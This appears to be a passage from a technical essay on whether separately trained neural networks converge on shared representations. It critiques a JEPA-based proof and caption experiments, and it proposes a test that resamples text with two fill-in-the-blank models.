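But the theorem has a problem when the information is exactly invariant. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, points out that if every observation determines the scene, all functions of the scene have eigenvalue one. If a network has room for only a few functions, the training objective then doesn't determine which ones it learns. With 60 scenes and vectors of length 8, the optimal solutions form a 436-dimensional family, and rotations account for only 28 of these dimensions. Two optimal networks can be completely uncorrelated. The smallest case where this happens has three scenes and one number per scene, as in the example of Alice and Bob.

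The theorem is still true, but it assumes a unique solution, and here the solution is unique only if the vectors are long enough to represent every function of the scene. Natural latents have the same limitation, since they are unique only up to relabeling. Some functions of the scene become more important than others only if the positive pairs connect different scenes, and someone has to choose which scenes count as related.

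Real captions avoid this extreme because they omit some facts about the scene. Facts that nearly every caption mentions have eigenvalues close to one, and facts that few captions mention have much smaller eigenvalues. These omissions break the assumption that each observation determines the scene. Balestriero and LeCun say that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly.

The experiments still support the advice about pairs. In one, three text networks trained on the captions of 29,000 photographs, five per photograph, and each was compared with a separately trained image network. The nearest-neighbour score was 0.062 for the network trained on different captions of the same photograph, 0.047 for one trained on fragments of a single caption, and 0.042 for one trained to predict the next word. In a much larger experiment, a text network with 109 million parameters scored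 0.184 on the Wikipedia pictures, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion.

The agreement was also strongest in the leading directions, as near-invariance would predict. After the best rotation, the correlation between the text and image networks was 0.70 along the text network's first direction and fell to about 0.1 by the 60th. However, Balestriero and LeCun note that noise in the weaker directions could produce the same pattern.

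### Data made by people

Networks may also agree because people made their training data. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that models trained on the same dataset could become more similar just by learning its quirks. Agreement between models trained on pictures and models trained on text is therefore stronger evidence. But pictures and captions aren't independent samples of the world, and the computer vision researcher Alexei Efros told the magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement falls when an item can have more than one valid match.

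The problem is worse when models write the captions. In Balestriero and LeCun's larger experiments, an image captioner wrote two of the three texts for each picture. Its vision component was CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, so the captions could carry information from that training into the new network. When the researchers replaced these captions with paraphrases written without access to the picture, the score in one comparison fell from 0.107 to 0.060. This doesn't affect their comparison of different training methods on identical texts, but it weakens the claim that text alone gave the network a representation like a vision model's.

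This objection is only about why the networks share concepts. People write about kosher food in many places, so the concept is redundant in text, and two networks trained on text are likely to learn it. That is weak evidence about what a system would learn from an environment without people. Comparing networks trained on different kinds of uncaptioned physical measurements, such as satellite images of clouds and barometer readings from the ground, would be more informative. People would still have chosen the instruments, but their words wouldn't be in the data.

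*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical objection, that similarity scores based on correlations can't determine what a representation is about. Suppose a network responds in the same way to dogs and to foxes seen in the dark. Its response could mean "dog", with some mistakes, or "dog or fox in the dark". Two networks with the same response would agree perfectly under either interpretation. The invariant sigma-algebra has the same limitation, because it specifies which cases a concept separates but not which responses are mistakes.

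### Resampling text with two trained models

A more direct test would run the resampling chain itself, which none of the convergence studies described here has done. A fill-in-the-blank model such as BERT gives a probability distribution for a hidden word based on all the other words in a passage, which is the kind of conditional distribution the chain needs.

One possible test uses a hundred passages and two fill-in-the-blank models trained separately. Starting from each passage, the first model's chain repeatedly hides one word and draws a replacement from the model's prediction, until every word has been redrawn many times. Repeating this process produces many resampled versions of each passage. For each pair of passages, a classifier is then trained to tell which one a resampled version came from. If it can't do better than chance on new versions, the chain has probably lost whatever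 distinguished the two passages. The results roughly group the passages by what the chain still preserves. The same procedure with the second model gives another grouping, and the two groupings can be compared even if the models use different labels or distances.

This procedure uses only the models' predictions, so it would show that the two chains preserve similar information, but not that the models represent it internally. To check whether they do, we could train a simple classifier on each model's internal vectors to identify a passage's group. If this worked for both models, they would share a concept in a sense close to the one in the translation theorems.

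The models would also need to divide text into the same tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. One model may treat "unbelievable" as a single token while another splits it into three. Redrawing one fragment given the other two would usually restore the same word, so the second model's chain would preserve the word for longer. The chains could therefore differ because their variables differ, even if the models share the same concepts.

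The test has to compare how quickly the two chains lose information about their starting states, because exact invariance can't distinguish the models. A standard fill-in-the-blank model gives every token a positive probability in every position, so both chains have a single component and conserve nothing exactly.

Some facts about a passage, such as its language, might persist longer than any experiment could run. Suppose a model gives French words a probability of one in a million while a passage is mostly English, and ten French words must appear in a row before the rest of the passage changes language. The probability of this happening in any given ten successive redraws is 10⁻⁶⁰. We could make the language exactly invariant by forbidding words below some probability, but what the chain conserved would then depend on the cutoff we chose.

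A harder problem is that the model's predictions may not fit any joint distribution, like the contradictory rules for the coin and its record. Nothing in the model's training guarantees consistent predictions. For two positions with possible words a or a′ and b or b′, consistency requires

[P(a | b) P(a′ | b′)] / [P(a′ | b) P(a | b′)] = [P(b | a) P(b′ | a′)] / [P(b′ | a) P(b | a′)],

because both sides equal the same ratio of joint probabilities.

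Suppose the first word is "hot" or "cold" and the second is "tea" or "beer". When predicting the first word, a model gives a 90% probability to "hot" before "tea" and to "cold" before "beer", so the left side is 81. When predicting the second, it gives an 80% probability to "tea" after "hot" and to "beer" after "cold", so the right side is 16. No joint distribution fits both sets of predictions. If we redraw the two words in turn, the long-run share of phrases that are "hot tea" or "cold beer" is 90% just after we redraw the first word and 80% just after we redraw the second. If we choose which word to redraw at random, the long-run share is 85%.

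If every probability is positive, repeatedly redrawing all the words eventually erases all information about the starting passage, whatever the order. But the order may affect which facts last longest, so one precaution would be to repeat the test in several orders and trust only the groupings that stay roughly the same.

We could also use models that predict text from left to right. Multiplying the probabilities such a model gives each successive token yields a probability for the whole passage, so the model has a consistent joint distribution. To redraw one token, we would calculate the passage's probability with each possible token in that position, then choose a token in proportion to these probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each redraw would require 50,000 such calculations. It would take less computation to draw a replacement from a fill-in-the-blank model and use the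 left-to-right model to accept or reject it. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm does this in a way that preserves the left-to-right model's distribution, though the chain might take longer to lose the details of its starting passage because we would reject some replacements.
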